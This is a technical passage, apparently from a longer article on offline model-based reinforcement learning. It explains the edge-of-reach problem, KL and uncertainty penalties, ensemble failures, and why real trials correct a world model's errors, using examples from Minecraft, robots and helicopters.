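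### Failures that persist with a perfect model

Shorter rollouts limit accumulating error but create another problem. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that researchers have blamed model errors for failures with a different cause. They took a leading offline method, which trains a policy on short rollouts that start from recorded states, and replaced its learned model with the simulator's true dynamics. This should have improved the policy if model errors were the main problem.

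On most of the tasks, scores fell sharply when the true dynamics replaced the learned model. The scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert gets 100. A simulated two-legged walker scored between 88 and 115 with the learned model, depending on the dataset, but only between 7 and 8 with the true dynamics. A one-legged hopper fell from 107 to 17 on one dataset and from 113 to 6 on another. Only HalfCheetah, a running robot, largely kept its performance.

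The explanation lies in how the method learns values. It uses nearly the same rule as model-free offline reinforcement learning, with the policy's own choice of action in place of the maximum:

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).

Training updates the value on the left of the formula, using the value on the right as a target. Suppose a policy can reach some state only on the last step of a rollout. That state appears on the right but never on the left, so training uses its value without ever correcting it. If the value is too high, the error spreads back to the states before it, and the policy learns to head for that last state. Sims and colleagues call such states edge-of-reach states.

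Sims and colleagues confirmed this with a point that moves around a flat surface according to known rules. Rollouts started in a small square and lasted 10 steps, while a full episode lasted 30. The policy improved at first, then began to head for an arbitrary spot at the edge regardless of reward, while its estimated values grew without limit. The problem disappeared when they supplied the correct values for edge-of-reach states alone, which made up 0.4% of the states that came up in training.

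"The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning" argues that existing methods worked with learned models partly by accident. These methods lower the predicted reward where the model is uncertain, which tends to be far from the data, where the edge-of-reach states also lie. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalty vanishes and the value estimates for those states stay too high. The paper's own method, RAVL, trains several value networks and uses the lowest estimate. With the true dynamics, it scored between 86 and 104 on the walker.

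This is a strong objection to treating every failure of offline training as exploitation of the world model, but it doesn't explain all of them. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom agent had no value network, since the evolutionary algorithm counted how long each policy survived, so the vanishing fireballs must have come from the world model itself. Sims and colleagues also note that the edge-of-reach problem dominates on the benchmark they used because learned models are very accurate there, and that the two problems may be mixed elsewhere. The optimiser's curse applies to both problems, whether the errors are in the predicted events or in the estimated value of what comes after.

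Dreamer 4 could suffer from either kind of error. Its value head estimates the return from the last state of each imagined rollout, so that rollout can't correct the estimate for that state. Starting rollouts from moments throughout the human recordings should help, because a state that ends one rollout will often resemble the start or middle of another. It doesn't help with states unlike anything in the recordings. No published experiment on Dreamer 4 separates the two kinds of error, which matters for choosing a remedy because a more accurate world model would not correct a false value for a state that appears only at the end of rollouts.

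Extreme overestimates of value are easy to recognize, because if rewards in the model never exceed r, no correct value can exceed r/(1 − γ). In the failed runs that Sims and colleagues examined, rewards in the model stayed below 10 and γ was 0.99, so no correct value could exceed 1,000. Only rewards of around 100 million could have justified the estimated values.

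## Keeping the policy close to what humans did

Researchers who can't run real trials can still make it harder for the policy to exploit the world model's errors. They usually penalise the policy for departing from human behaviour. They can also lower the predicted reward where the world model's predictions seem uncertain, keep imagined rollouts short, or give less weight to rollouts that look wrong. These methods restrain the policy without correcting the model's errors.

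### The KL penalty

A KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty compares the policy π with the human prior policy π_H, a behaviour-cloned policy that stands in for what people do. In a given situation, the gap between them is

KL(π‖π_H) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / π_H(a)),

where the sum runs over the available actions. The gap is zero if the two policies give every action the same probability, and positive otherwise. If Q(a) is the value that the world model predicts for action a, training maximises

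Σ π(a) Q(a) − β KL(π‖π_H).

The number β sets the price of departing from human behaviour. The best policy at that price is

π*(a) = π_H(a) exp(Q(a)/β) / Z,

where Z = Σ π_H(a) exp(Q(a)/β) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for π_H(a) and substitute the result into the quantity that training maximises, which then becomes

β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*.

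The policy therefore weights each action's human probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's predicted value. In the two-recipe example, people choose the useless recipe B once in 1,000 visits, and the predicted values are 0.95 for B and 0.80 for the proven recipe A. The policy's odds of choosing B over A are (0.001 / 0.999) × exp(0.15/β).

| β | Probability of choosing B | Value predicted by the model | True value |
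|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.0% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 64% | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The policy switches abruptly from A to B as β decreases. B becomes the more likely choice once its predicted advantage exceeds β × ln(999), which happens here when β falls below about 0.022. This threshold grows only logarithmically as B becomes rarer, so rarity gives limited protection. If people chose B a million times less often, the required advantage would only triple.

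Now suppose that recipe B is a real shortcut and works 95% of the time, as the model predicts. The formula contains only the human probability and the predicted value, and neither has changed, so the policy chooses B exactly as often as it did when the prediction was wrong. At β = 0.05 it uses the shortcut on 2% of visits and gains less than 0.003 over human play, out of a possible 0.15.

It does use the fact that people avoid recipe B, which world-model training ignores. But it treats avoidance the same way whether people know that the recipe fails or have never thought of it. It also depends on the accuracy of the cloned policy. With 500 visits and no use of B, the recordings show that B is rare but not exactly how rare, so the cloned policy's estimate could be wrong. If that estimate were 2% instead of 0.1%, the trained policy would choose B 29% of the time at β = 0.05.

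A policy can also reach unfamiliar situations through a series of ordinary actions. If people choose each of two movements half the time and the policy always chooses the first, the penalty is only β × ln 2 at each step. After 20 steps, or one second of Minecraft, the policy has done something that people would do about once in a million tries. The granite pickaxe is an example. Only the choice of granite is odd, so the penalty works only if the cloned policy has learned that players avoid granite.

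### Dreamer 4's version

Hafner and colleagues use a frozen copy of the cloned policy head as the human prior policy and give the KL penalty a weight of 0.3. They adapt PMPO by reversing the direction of its KL penalty, to hold the policy more firmly to reasonable behaviour.

The direction matters because KL(π‖π_H) averages over the actions that the policy takes, while KL(π_H‖π) averages over those that people take. Suppose people choose recipe B once in 1,000 visits and recipe A otherwise, while the policy chooses each half the time. The first measure is then 2.76 and the second is 0.69. If people chose B only once in a billion visits, the first would rise to 9.67 and the second would stay at 0.69. Dreamer 4 uses the first, so the penalty for choosing an action grows as that action becomes rarer among people.

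Dreamer 4's penalty weight of 0.3 can't be compared with the values of β in the table. In the recipe example, the penalty is weighed against the size of the predicted values, so a large enough error in those values always outweighs it. Dreamer 4's updates use only the sign of the advantage, so an absurdly high predicted value has no more effect than a slightly high one. Hafner and colleagues report that the balance between the penalty and the rest of the objective is very robust in practice.

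On TalkRL, Hafner compared the penalty to the one developers use when they train language models on human feedback. He said a policy needs it where the recordings don't cover everything the policy could do, and gave the false pickaxe recipe as an example. With better coverage, his team could use a much weaker penalty. Likewise, in the recipe example, the policy would avoid B at any β if the model correctly predicted that B was worthless.

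### Lowering the value of uncertain actions

A KL penalty discourages everything that people rarely do, including actions whose results the model can predict well. If the recordings contained five million visits to the crafting table instead of 500, they would include about 5,000 uses of recipe B. The model could then predict what B does, but the KL penalty would be the same. Pessimism penalises the model's uncertainty instead, so a policy can freely use a rare action if there is enough data to predict its result.

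*MOPO* (2020) introduced the best-known version. It trains the policy on the reduced reward

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's uncertainty about taking action a in state s, and λ sets how heavily to penalise it. The main theorem of *MOPO* states that the trained policy can be as good as any policy that keeps to situations where uncertainty is small.

The reasoning is short. Let U(π) be the total discounted uncertainty that a policy meets, and assume that λU(π) is at least as large as the model's error about the policy's return. As before, J is the real return and Ĵ the return in the model. The penalised return J̃(π) = Ĵ(π) − λU(π) then satisfies

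J(π) − 2λU(π) ≤ J̃(π) ≤ J(π).

Training picks the policy π̂ with the highest penalised return. For any other policy π,

J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π).

If the model's uncertainty is low along the path of some good policy, π̂ is therefore nearly as good as that policy or better. The uncertainty is normally low for human behaviour, because the model learned from it, so π̂ should not be much worse than the people in the recordings.

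MOReL, which Rahul Kidambi and colleagues published the same year, uses a hard cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. It sorts state-action pairs into known and unknown. An imagined rollout that reaches an unknown pair moves to a halt state, where the policy receives a large negative reward and the rollout ends. The policy therefore learns to stay where the model is reliable.

Both methods measure uncertainty with an ensemble, a group of world models trained on the same data from different random starting points. The models' predictions should agree where there is enough data and differ where data are missing. A common choice for u is the standard deviation of these predictions, while MOReL compares the models in pairs and calls a state-action pair unknown if any two predictions differ by more than a threshold. Disagreement should stay low for an outcome that is random but well recorded, such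 as a fair coin toss, because every model learns the same odds.

Pessimism about events doesn't correct a false value estimate at the end of a rollout. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) addresses value errors by training several value networks. Its planner chooses actions by improving a few imagined sequences, and it lowers a sequence's score when the networks disagree, including about its final state. The system learns online, but the penalty needs no new trials.

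### When the models agree and are wrong

MOPO's guarantee assumes that the penalty is at least as large as the model's error. Suppose five models rate recipe B at 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97. Their actual error is about 0.95, but their standard deviation is only 0.014, so λ would have to exceed 10 before the policy preferred recipe A. A penalty strong enough to keep the policy from choosing recipe B would also keep it away from many actions that the models predict well.

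Such agreement is likely when all the models generalise in the same way. The models in an ensemble can make the same guess about granite even when the recordings don't determine what it does. If every network has the same design and has seen only working recipes, all of them may extend the pattern to granite.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) shows the effect in a much simpler problem. It trained an ensemble of ordinary ReLU networks to predict a quantity that falls with distance from a centre, then tested them at distances outside the training data. The predictions of ReLU networks continue in a straight line beyond their data, and in this test they all continued in the same direction. The networks were badly wrong but hardly disagreed, which the paper calls "consensus without competence". *Position* (2025) reports a related problem inside the range of the data, where a setting that kept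 every network's predictions too smooth gave them all the same error.

How well disagreement works also depends on the actions being evaluated. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compared disagreement with actual prediction error across a family of five models. The correlation was 0.678 when the actions came from a policy trained for the task, but only 0.027 when the actions were random. A policy in imagination training begins with familiar actions and may move towards unfamiliar ones, so disagreement can become less reliable as the need to detect errors grows.

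In a long rollout, the model may also predict a return to familiar states when the same actions would not lead there in reality. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the type of recurrent world model used in earlier versions of Dreamer. They started rollouts in unfamiliar states on simulated control tasks and used an ensemble of five predictors to measure disagreement. The rollouts tended to drift towards situations common in the training data. Disagreement then fell, although the predictions were moving away from what the same actions would really have caused.

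This can also raise predicted returns, because a trained policy may already have been doing well in the familiar situations. The result resembles success bias, but it comes from the model's own dynamics over many steps. Berger and colleagues describe their plots of the drift as observations rather than definitive findings, and they didn't test Dreamer 4's transformer.

### Pessimism on a walking robot

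*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) uses pessimism to train a real four-legged robot, ANYmal D, to walk at a commanded speed. Its world model predicts joint positions, speeds and forces instead of images. Five small output networks share one larger network, and the penalty grows the more their predictions disagree. Imagined rollouts last 100 steps, or two seconds of walking.

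The results depended on the strength of the penalty, λ. With λ at 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in the model, but outside it the robot collided with things or failed to walk. With λ at 1, the robot walked. With λ at 2 or above, it mostly stood still, because the model could predict standing reliably. In simulated tests on other robots, methods without the penalty also led to falls, but leaving it out did less harm on a reaching task when the data covered that task well.

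To test the method on real data, Li and colleagues recorded about an hour of the robot walking under an existing controller, which followed random speed commands inside a safety boundary. They trained a policy from these recordings and show it running on the robot in a video, but give no success rate. They acknowledge that the real data alone didn't make training fully stable. The recordings lacked labels for when the feet touched the ground. They also contained no falls or collisions, so the model could learn about those only from added simulation data.

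Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested how well the disagreement in the released version of this model matches its errors. Over 100 steps, larger disagreement generally went with larger errors (rank correlation 0.90), but the disagreement was far too small. If it measured spread correctly, the true outcome would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction 68% of the time, but over 100 steps it did so only 4.6% of the time.

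A larger λ can make up for an estimate that is too small by a constant factor, but the disagreement was 6.6 times too small at the first step and 31 times too small over 100 steps. Singh gives two main causes. Each of the five output networks shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so they can't disagree about a mistake in the shared part. The code also feeds all five the same average prediction at each step, which keeps their errors from diverging. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, the figure of 4.6% rose to 33%.

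MOPO's guarantee needs the penalty to cover the error at every step, so even the shortfall at the first step matters. But Singh trained no policies, so the tests don't show how much harm it does in practice. The tests also used recordings of one robot with one gait, where errors are easiest to rank correctly, so the results don't conflict with the near-zero correlation that *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* found for random actions.

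### Limiting the imagined rollout

Another way to limit the damage is to give errors less time to accumulate. MOPO and MOReL start short rollouts from recorded states, so the policy is never more than a few steps from real data. Dreamer 4 takes only one rollout from each starting point, to increase variety. Sims and colleagues identified a drawback of short rollouts: training never corrects the values of states that appear only at the end. Short rollouts also don't prevent errors that appear in a single step, such as a granite pickaxe.

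The starting point of a rollout also matters, so *WoVR* starts some rollouts close to the decisive moments of a task. Its world model generates eight frames at a time from the four most recent frames and the first frame of the episode. Including the first frame helps keep the layout of the scene stable. For a rollout that starts in the middle of a task, the four recent frames come from a recorded attempt, shortly before the point where the original policy usually gets into trouble. The researchers choose this point once for each task, so they don't have to search every recording for it.

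On two groups of tasks from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, the average success rate was 79.7% when all rollouts started at the beginning and 82.5% when some started near these moments. The original policy succeeded 50.0% of the time, so the choice of starting point accounts for a small part of the total gain. The world model learned from the policy's own attempts, including 1,000 new ones added partway through training, so these results aren't purely offline either.

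### Scoring rollouts for hallucination

Ensembles of large video models take a lot of compute, since each member may have billions of parameters. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one behind WorldSync) instead trains one extra network to estimate how far a generated clip is from reality.

To make training examples, they run recorded actions from both successful and failed attempts in the world model and compare the generated clips with the real ones. They compare the scene's appearance, depth and motion, as well as general image quality, and use the results to calculate a hallucination score between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict this score from the generated clip, the actions and two earlier images, so it can judge a new rollout without the real outcome.

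During policy training, the score H reduces the reward R:

R̂ = (1 − αH) × R.

With α = 0.3, a success with a score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.85 instead of 1. A failure with a reward of 0 stays at 0, so the method only lowers the reward for doubtful successes.

People labelled 50 clips to test the network and judged 18 of them to be hallucinated. The network scored a hallucinated clip higher than a non-hallucinated one about 94% of the time. A score based on image quality alone did so only 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing, so a sharp picture did not indicate a correct prediction.

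The effect on policies was more mixed. The figures below are all LIBERO success rates after 200 training steps, with the same world model design and no new trials during policy training.

| Task group | Original policy (%) | Without the score (%) | With the score, α = 0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Object | 36.3 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| Goal | 48.2 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
| Average | 48.7 | 60.9 | 63.7 |

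Most of the average improvement comes from the Spatial tasks. On the Goal tasks, the score slightly reduced success at α = 0.3, but success rose to 66.2% at α = 1. Chen and colleagues also tested two tasks on a real G1 humanoid robot. The policy trained with the score succeeded in 32 of 40 trials, compared with 29 for WoVR and 27 for the original policy. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

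HaWMPO's hallucination score helps only when it differs among the successful rollouts in a group, so it can fail when several rollouts exploit the same error. HaWMPO scales rewards within each group, as Prophet does. If every success in the group has the same hallucination score, all their rewards shrink by the same factor, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the reduction.

The network must also recognise errors it never saw in training, because the real clips show only the outcomes of actions actually taken. It may do well with a cup that vanishes or an arm that bends the wrong way, since its examples probably include those faults. A believable object that should not exist, such as a granite pickaxe, would be much harder to recognise as an error.

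### The case for staying offline

A modest improvement on human behaviour may be the right goal when a failed trial could injure a patient or wreck an expensive machine. A hospital would benefit from a treatment policy that does better than its doctors do now without taking risks they would refuse, even if it isn't the best possible policy.

A KL penalty can limit those risks even if the world model is wrong. From the formula for the best policy, no action can become more likely than

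π_H(a) × exp((Q_max − Q_min)/β),

where Q_max and Q_min are the highest and lowest predicted values. If predicted values lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.25, the factor is e⁴, or about 55. An action that people take once in a million decisions will then have a probability of at most 55 in a million, whatever the model predicts for it. Pessimism offers nothing comparable, because its guarantee depends on a correct estimate of the model's errors.

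This limit applies to single decisions, so the risk still adds up over a long task. It also holds only if the cloned policy has the human probabilities right. The same limit restricts useful actions that people rarely take. At β = 0.25, a real shortcut with recipe B's numbers would become less than twice as likely as it is among people, so the policy would hardly use it.

But a policy can often improve a lot without doing anything new, because cloned policies usually perform far below the people they copy. Dreamer 4 made many more iron pickaxes than its cloned version, even with a KL penalty. A policy can also combine the best parts of different recordings, as in Levine and colleagues' soup example. A world model is most reliable for these improvements, since they use actions that people have taken many times.

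A cautious policy may still perform worse than the humans it learned from. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026), which considers MOPO for a task that rules out trial and error, notes that in practice MOPO often fails to match experts even when the data include their decisions. If the penalty is too strong or falls in the wrong places, the policy can lose good human habits as well as dangerous new ones.

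The penalty's strength is the hardest thing to choose offline. In the recipe example, lowering β from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the predicted value from 0.80 to 0.95 while the true value falls from 0.78 to zero, so tuning β by the model's predictions would select the worst setting in the table. Li and colleagues found the right λ by testing policies outside the model, and Chen and colleagues needed test results to learn that the Goal tasks need a larger α. A team that can't run such tests can set a strong penalty in advance and accept a smaller gain, but it won't know whether the policy is better than the people it learned from until someone tries it.

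## Why trying the policy for real corrects the model

A policy that exploits a world model's errors is also an efficient way to find them. Training in imagination moves the policy towards actions whose results the model predicts too favourably. When researchers then run the policy in the real environment, it takes those actions and fails, and the recording contains the transition that the human data lacked. In Minecraft, the policy would try to craft a pickaxe from granite and sticks, and the recording would give the world model its first example of that recipe failing.

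### What one failed trial is worth

In the two-recipe example, the model rates the useless recipe B at 0.95 and the proven recipe A at 0.80. Suppose that the prediction for B carries as much weight as five observations, which the model has in effect borrowed from similar recipes. It then amounts to 4.75 successes in 5 attempts. One real attempt, which fails, changes the estimate to

4.75 / (5 + 1) = 0.79.

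The new estimate for B is below 0.80, so the retrained policy goes back to recipe A. More recordings of people choosing A would have left the estimate for B at 0.95. People choose B only once in 1,000 visits, so researchers would have to record about 1,000 more visits to expect one attempt at B.

The number of failures needed to bring the estimate below 0.80 depends on how much weight the borrowed evidence has. If it counts as n observations, k failures lower the estimate from 0.95 to 0.95n/(n + k), which drops below 0.80 once k exceeds about 0.19n, or after 19 failures when n is 100. Training a neural network doesn't involve such a count. The effect of one failure on the network's predictions depends on how often training repeats the clip and how the network generalises from it.

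Real trials also correct errors that come from hidden causes. In the example of the prize and the frog, the model would still predict a prize every time after training on more footage of the expert. A policy that opens boxes without knowing what the expert knows finds the frog half the time, and its own recordings show this.

### Overrated actions get tested and underrated ones don't

Trying the policy for real corrects the model only when it overestimates an action's value. The policy tries that action, and the result lowers the estimate. The policy avoids actions that the model underestimates, so no new evidence arrives to correct those estimates. This is why most of Sutton's maze programs found a way around a blocked path but missed a new shortcut.

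*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes the same process in model-free learning. An online agent chooses overrated actions more often, collects data on them and corrects its estimates. Without that new data, an offline agent's errors persist and spread to the values of other states. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) reports that agents without this correction developed a pronounced mismatch between imagined and real rollouts, and their value errors stayed large throughout training. The mismatch didn't always ruin the policy. The offline agent seemed less affected by its inflated values on one task, which was to make a four-legged robot run using camera images as input.

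Overestimates are more harmful offline because they can take over the finished policy, whereas an underestimate only means a missed opportunity. Online, underestimates are more harmful because they can last forever, while an overestimate leads to only a few failed trials. This explains why offline methods tend to be pessimistic and online methods often add a bonus for untried actions. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the pessimism to the assumption that the policy will be used without later correction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that online learning can be unsafe because it explores, and offline learning because it cannot check its extrapolations.

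Pessimism also slows correction. With a KL penalty of β = 0.05, the policy in the recipe example chooses B on 2% of visits, so it takes 50 visits on average to test B once. If failures do little harm, a team that plans to collect corrective data may want a weaker penalty than one that plans to deploy the policy without updating it.

Even a good action can be underrated through bad luck. If recipe B worked 95% of the time, its first attempt would still have a 5% chance of failing. The estimate would then fall to 0.79, and the policy would return to recipe A and never correct its estimate of B. The policy needs some exploration to recover from this. Testing B once loses at most 0.80 of a tool on average, and finding a recipe that is better by 0.15 makes up that loss within six visits. But if only one untried recipe in a hundred is any good, the search loses about 80 tools per discovery, which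 takes more than 500 visits to make up.

### Why the failures must run out

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that under certain conditions a policy can match a human teacher without deliberate exploration. They worked on autonomous helicopters, and the algorithms that had guarantees at the time could crash one by steering into every poorly understood situation. Their project's first crash happened while a human pilot was exploring this way, pushing the control sticks through their extreme ranges until the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

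Their procedure always runs the policy that looks best:

1. A teacher performs the task a number of times, and the program records the attempts and their average score.
2. The program fits a model to everything recorded so far and finds a nearly optimal policy in that model.
3. It runs this policy several times on the real system, and stops if the average score is within α/2 of the teacher's.
4. Otherwise, it adds the new recordings to the data and returns to step 2.

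The theorem guarantees, with high probability, that the final policy scores no more than α below the teacher after a bounded number of failed policies. The program must be given the reward function, and every attempt must have a fixed length. The environment must either have a finite number of states and actions, or follow an equation in which the next state depends linearly on the action and on known features of the current state, plus random noise. The teacher must also give enough demonstrations to make the model accurate about the teacher's policy.

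The proof turns each failure into evidence about the model. Let π_T be the teacher's policy and π the policy that looks best in the model, with J the real return and Ĵ the return in the model. Leaving small errors aside, a failed test means that

Ĵ(π) ≥ Ĵ(π_T) ≈ J(π_T) > J(π).

The first step holds because the program could have picked the teacher's policy but chose π. The second holds because the model is accurate about the teacher, and the third because π failed. So the model's estimate of π's performance must have been too high. By the simulation lemma, this can happen only if π is reasonably likely to reach state-action pairs that the model predicts badly. Each failure therefore has a good chance of adding data where the model is wrong. In a finite world, each pair needs only a limited amount of data before the model predicts it accurately, so the failures must eventually stop.

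Real trials may take a very long time to correct the model. In a world with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and rewards between 0 and 1, with α = 1 and 95% confidence, Abbeel and Ng's formula allows about eight trillion failed policies. This is a worst-case bound and real systems should do far better, but the theorem gives no reason to expect success after three or five rounds.

The guarantee also covers performance only up to the teacher's level. The procedure ends once a policy matches the teacher, so any better actions that the model underrates stay undiscovered. But the teacher doesn't have to be good. Abbeel and Ng note that the proof needs only an initial model that is accurate about at least one good policy, and that even bad demonstrations can provide this if they pass through the right states.

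### Refitting on a balanced mix

Abbeel and Ng assume that some model of the chosen kind describes the environment exactly. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) drops that assumption and compares fitting a model once with refitting it as the policy acts.

Fitting once is what they call the batch method. The program collects data from some exploration source, such as an expert at work, fits a model, and finds a policy π̂ in it. Let c(π) be the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often policy π produces a state-action pair and how often the exploration source does. For any other policy π′, the shortfall of π̂ satisfies

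J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ ε_plan + ½[c(π̂) + c(π′)] × K × ε.

Here ε is the model's average error on the training data, and ε_plan is the error from imperfect planning. K has (1 − γ)² in its denominator, so it grows with the horizon as in the older simulation lemma.

The bound can be large because c(π̂) depends on the policy, and nobody knows in advance which one training will produce. If human play is the exploration source in the recipe example, c is 1.001 for a policy that always chooses A but 1,000 for one that always chooses B. For the policy that chooses B, the bound multiplies the model's error by about 500. If people never choose B, c is infinite for that policy and the bound gives no guarantee. Ross and Bagnell show that the bound can't be improved in general, because in some cases the shortfall equals it.

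Their alternative adapts DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an earlier method for imitation learning. In each round, about half of the new data come from the exploration source and half from running the current policy. The program adds both to the store, refits the model to everything, and finds a new policy. The bound for the best policy found over all the rounds is

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ ε_plan + c(π′) × K × ε_mix,

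where ε_plan and ε_mix are now averages over the rounds, and ε_mix is the models' error on the mixed data. The factor c(π̂) has gone. To compare two policies, a model has to be accurate where each of them goes. If E_π is the error on the current policy's own steps and E_H the error on the exploration data, then the error that matters is at most

½[E_π + c(π′)E_H] ≤ c(π′) × ½[E_π + E_H],

because c(π′) is never below 1. The last bracket, halved, is the error on the mixed data, which is what training reduces. In the recipe example, with recipe A as the standard of comparison, the multiplier falls from about 500 to 1.001.

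This guarantee assumes that the exploration source covers a good policy, that the planner works well in each model, and that the learner is "no-regret", meaning that its average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. No-regret learners exist for linear models and other problems with a convex loss, but training a large video network isn't one of those problems. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee also covers only the best policy in the sequence or a random mixture of all the policies, though the last policy usually did just as well in their experiments.

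If the rounds don't lead to a good policy and the other premises hold, no model of the chosen kind fits the combined data, so the researchers know they need a better kind of model. With the batch method, they can get a low training error and a bad policy, and they can't tell from the data that the policy is bad.

Ross and Bagnell tested both methods on a simulated helicopter with a 21-number state and four controls. In one task, the helicopter had to hover in strong random disturbances, with either no control delay or a one-step delay that the linear models couldn't represent. In the other, the "nose-in funnel", it had to circle a point four times with its nose towards the centre. They tried three exploration sources: small random deviations from the desired path, an expert controller, and the expert with noise added to its commands. They collected 100 transitions per round for hovering and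 500 for the funnel, over 50 to 100 rounds, and averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

With the same amount of data, DAgger beat the batch method on all three tests, whichever source it used. Given enough rounds, DAgger did well with all three sources, while in each hovering test the batch method did well with only one, and not always the same one. At hovering, DAgger eventually outperformed the expert controller. The expert's model was accurate only near a perfect hover, and the disturbances kept pushing the helicopter away from that hover.

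Ross and Bagnell also ran Abbeel and Ng's method, which uses the expert only in the first round. It improved at first and then levelled off. They think this happened because no more expert data came in. As the policy's own data accumulate, a model that can't fit everything becomes less accurate on the expert's data, and so less able to predict that the expert's way is better.

### What decides the number of rounds

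The number of rounds needed to correct the model depends partly on how many separate errors the policy would act on. For example, a model might overrate 20 useless materials for pickaxes, and each round's policy might try only the one with the highest prediction. If each failure lowers only the prediction for the material tried, correcting all 20 takes 20 rounds. If one failure with granite also lowers the predictions for the other useless rocks, two or three rounds may be enough. Researchers can also test several materials per round by running varied policies.

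*Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives a more formal version of this argument for a model-free method that learns Q-values from recordings and new trials together. In each round, if the Q-values are accurate both on the recordings and wherever the current policy goes, that policy is at least as good as any policy the recordings cover. Otherwise, the policy must have gone somewhere significantly different from before, so the new data are informative. The bilinear rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the estimates can be wrong, limits how often this can happen, and the amount of data needed grows in proportion to it. In a world where everything generalises, the rank may be small even if there are countless states.

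In a small example, a learner starts in a room with two doors. The left door leads to a familiar room where every action earns 1. The right door leads to a room that the recordings never show, where one of two levers earns 1 and the other earns nothing. The recordings cover a perfect policy, which is to go left, but they don't show which lever earns 1. A learner that values both doors at 1 may go right and pull the wrong lever. If it learns only offline, it will repeat that mistake every time, but one real visit would show it which lever is the good one.

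Song and colleagues tested their method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game known for being hard to explore. Starting from 100,000 recorded steps, the method learned nearly ten times faster than an online method designed for the game. A well-known offline method failed completely on the same recordings. Behaviour cloning worked when most of the data came from an expert but failed when half of it was random.

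Errors can also hide behind one another. If the policy fails at the third step of a task, its trials reveal nothing about the tenth. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (a different group from the one behind *Counterfactual Rollouts*), prove that this sets a minimum number of rounds in the worst case, even if each round collects a great deal of data. In environments whose behaviour is linear in d known features, a task of H steps with N trials per round needs on the order of

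H / log_d(NH)

rounds, because each round extends the learner's knowledge by only a few steps. With d at 10, H at 100 and N at 1,000, that is 20, leaving aside a constant factor. Raising N to a million lowers it only to 12.5. If each round can run only one policy that makes no random choices, the minimum is on the order of d × H, or 1,000. Huang and colleagues compare the problem to a medical treatment in stages, where patients who get a poor first stage leave before anyone can learn about the second.

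These minimums apply to learners that start with no data. Human recordings of the whole task should help a lot, because they show the later stages before the policy can reach them, but they don't show the policy's own mistakes in those stages. At Dreamer 4's success rates, the policy would have the right tool to mine diamonds in about 29 episodes of a 100-episode round, and would probably get one diamond at most.

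*Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) gives some evidence that a few large rounds of data collection can be enough. Its method, BREMEN, learned to control four kinds of simulated robot from scratch in 5 to 10 deployments, each using a different policy to collect 100,000 or 200,000 transitions. A standard model-free method changes its policy after every step, which amounts to at least 100,000 deployments, and an earlier model-based method used 100 to 300. Repeating existing offline methods between deployments made little progress. However, the model-free method needed substantially fewer transitions in total than BREMEN when it could update at every step.

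After each round, BREMEN clones the policy that just collected data, then trains from the clone in small steps. This keeps the policy close to the latest data rather than the original behaviour. Over ten rounds it can change a lot while going only slightly beyond the available data in each. With a fixed human prior policy, the KL penalty would keep pulling the policy back to its starting point.

Researchers can also choose trials deliberately instead of running only the policy that looks best. In *Leveraging Offline Data in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Wagenmaker and Pacchiano (2022) work out how few real episodes a learner needs when it already has a dataset, again for environments that are linear in known features. Their algorithm explores what the dataset doesn't cover, but only as far as needed to find a good policy. The amount of data needed to rule out a worse policy is inversely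 proportional to the square of how much worse it is, so rejecting one that is worse by 0.8 takes far less data than rejecting one that is worse by 0.01. They prove that combining recordings with real trials can work better than using either alone.

An offline method may return a nearly optimal policy without any way to verify that the policy is good, and verification requires broader data coverage than finding the policy does. Real trials correct the model and also supply some of this coverage.

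### Where correction breaks down

All of these results assume that another trial can follow a failed one. In the theorems, a crashed helicopter is just a low score. Abbeel and Ng argue that policies that try to perform well are usually gentler than exploratory ones, and report that none of the many dozens they flew deliberately jerked the helicopter back and forth. This is reassuring about their helicopter, but the proof doesn't guarantee that policies will be gentle. A model fitted only to safe flights may overrate a dangerous manoeuvre, and a policy trying to perform well will then attempt it. Where a failure would be irreversible, the restraints from offline learning can still rule out the dangerous actions while trials correct the model's errors about the rest.

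Corrections can also spread too far. If a failure with granite lowers the model's prediction for every unusual rock, the policy will also stop trying blackstone, which does work. The model will then keep underestimating blackstone, because no new trials will correct it. If the model can't distinguish two rocks, perhaps because the tokenizer redraws both in the same way, the data for them will conflict. With equal numbers of successes for one and failures for the other, its best prediction is 50% for both.

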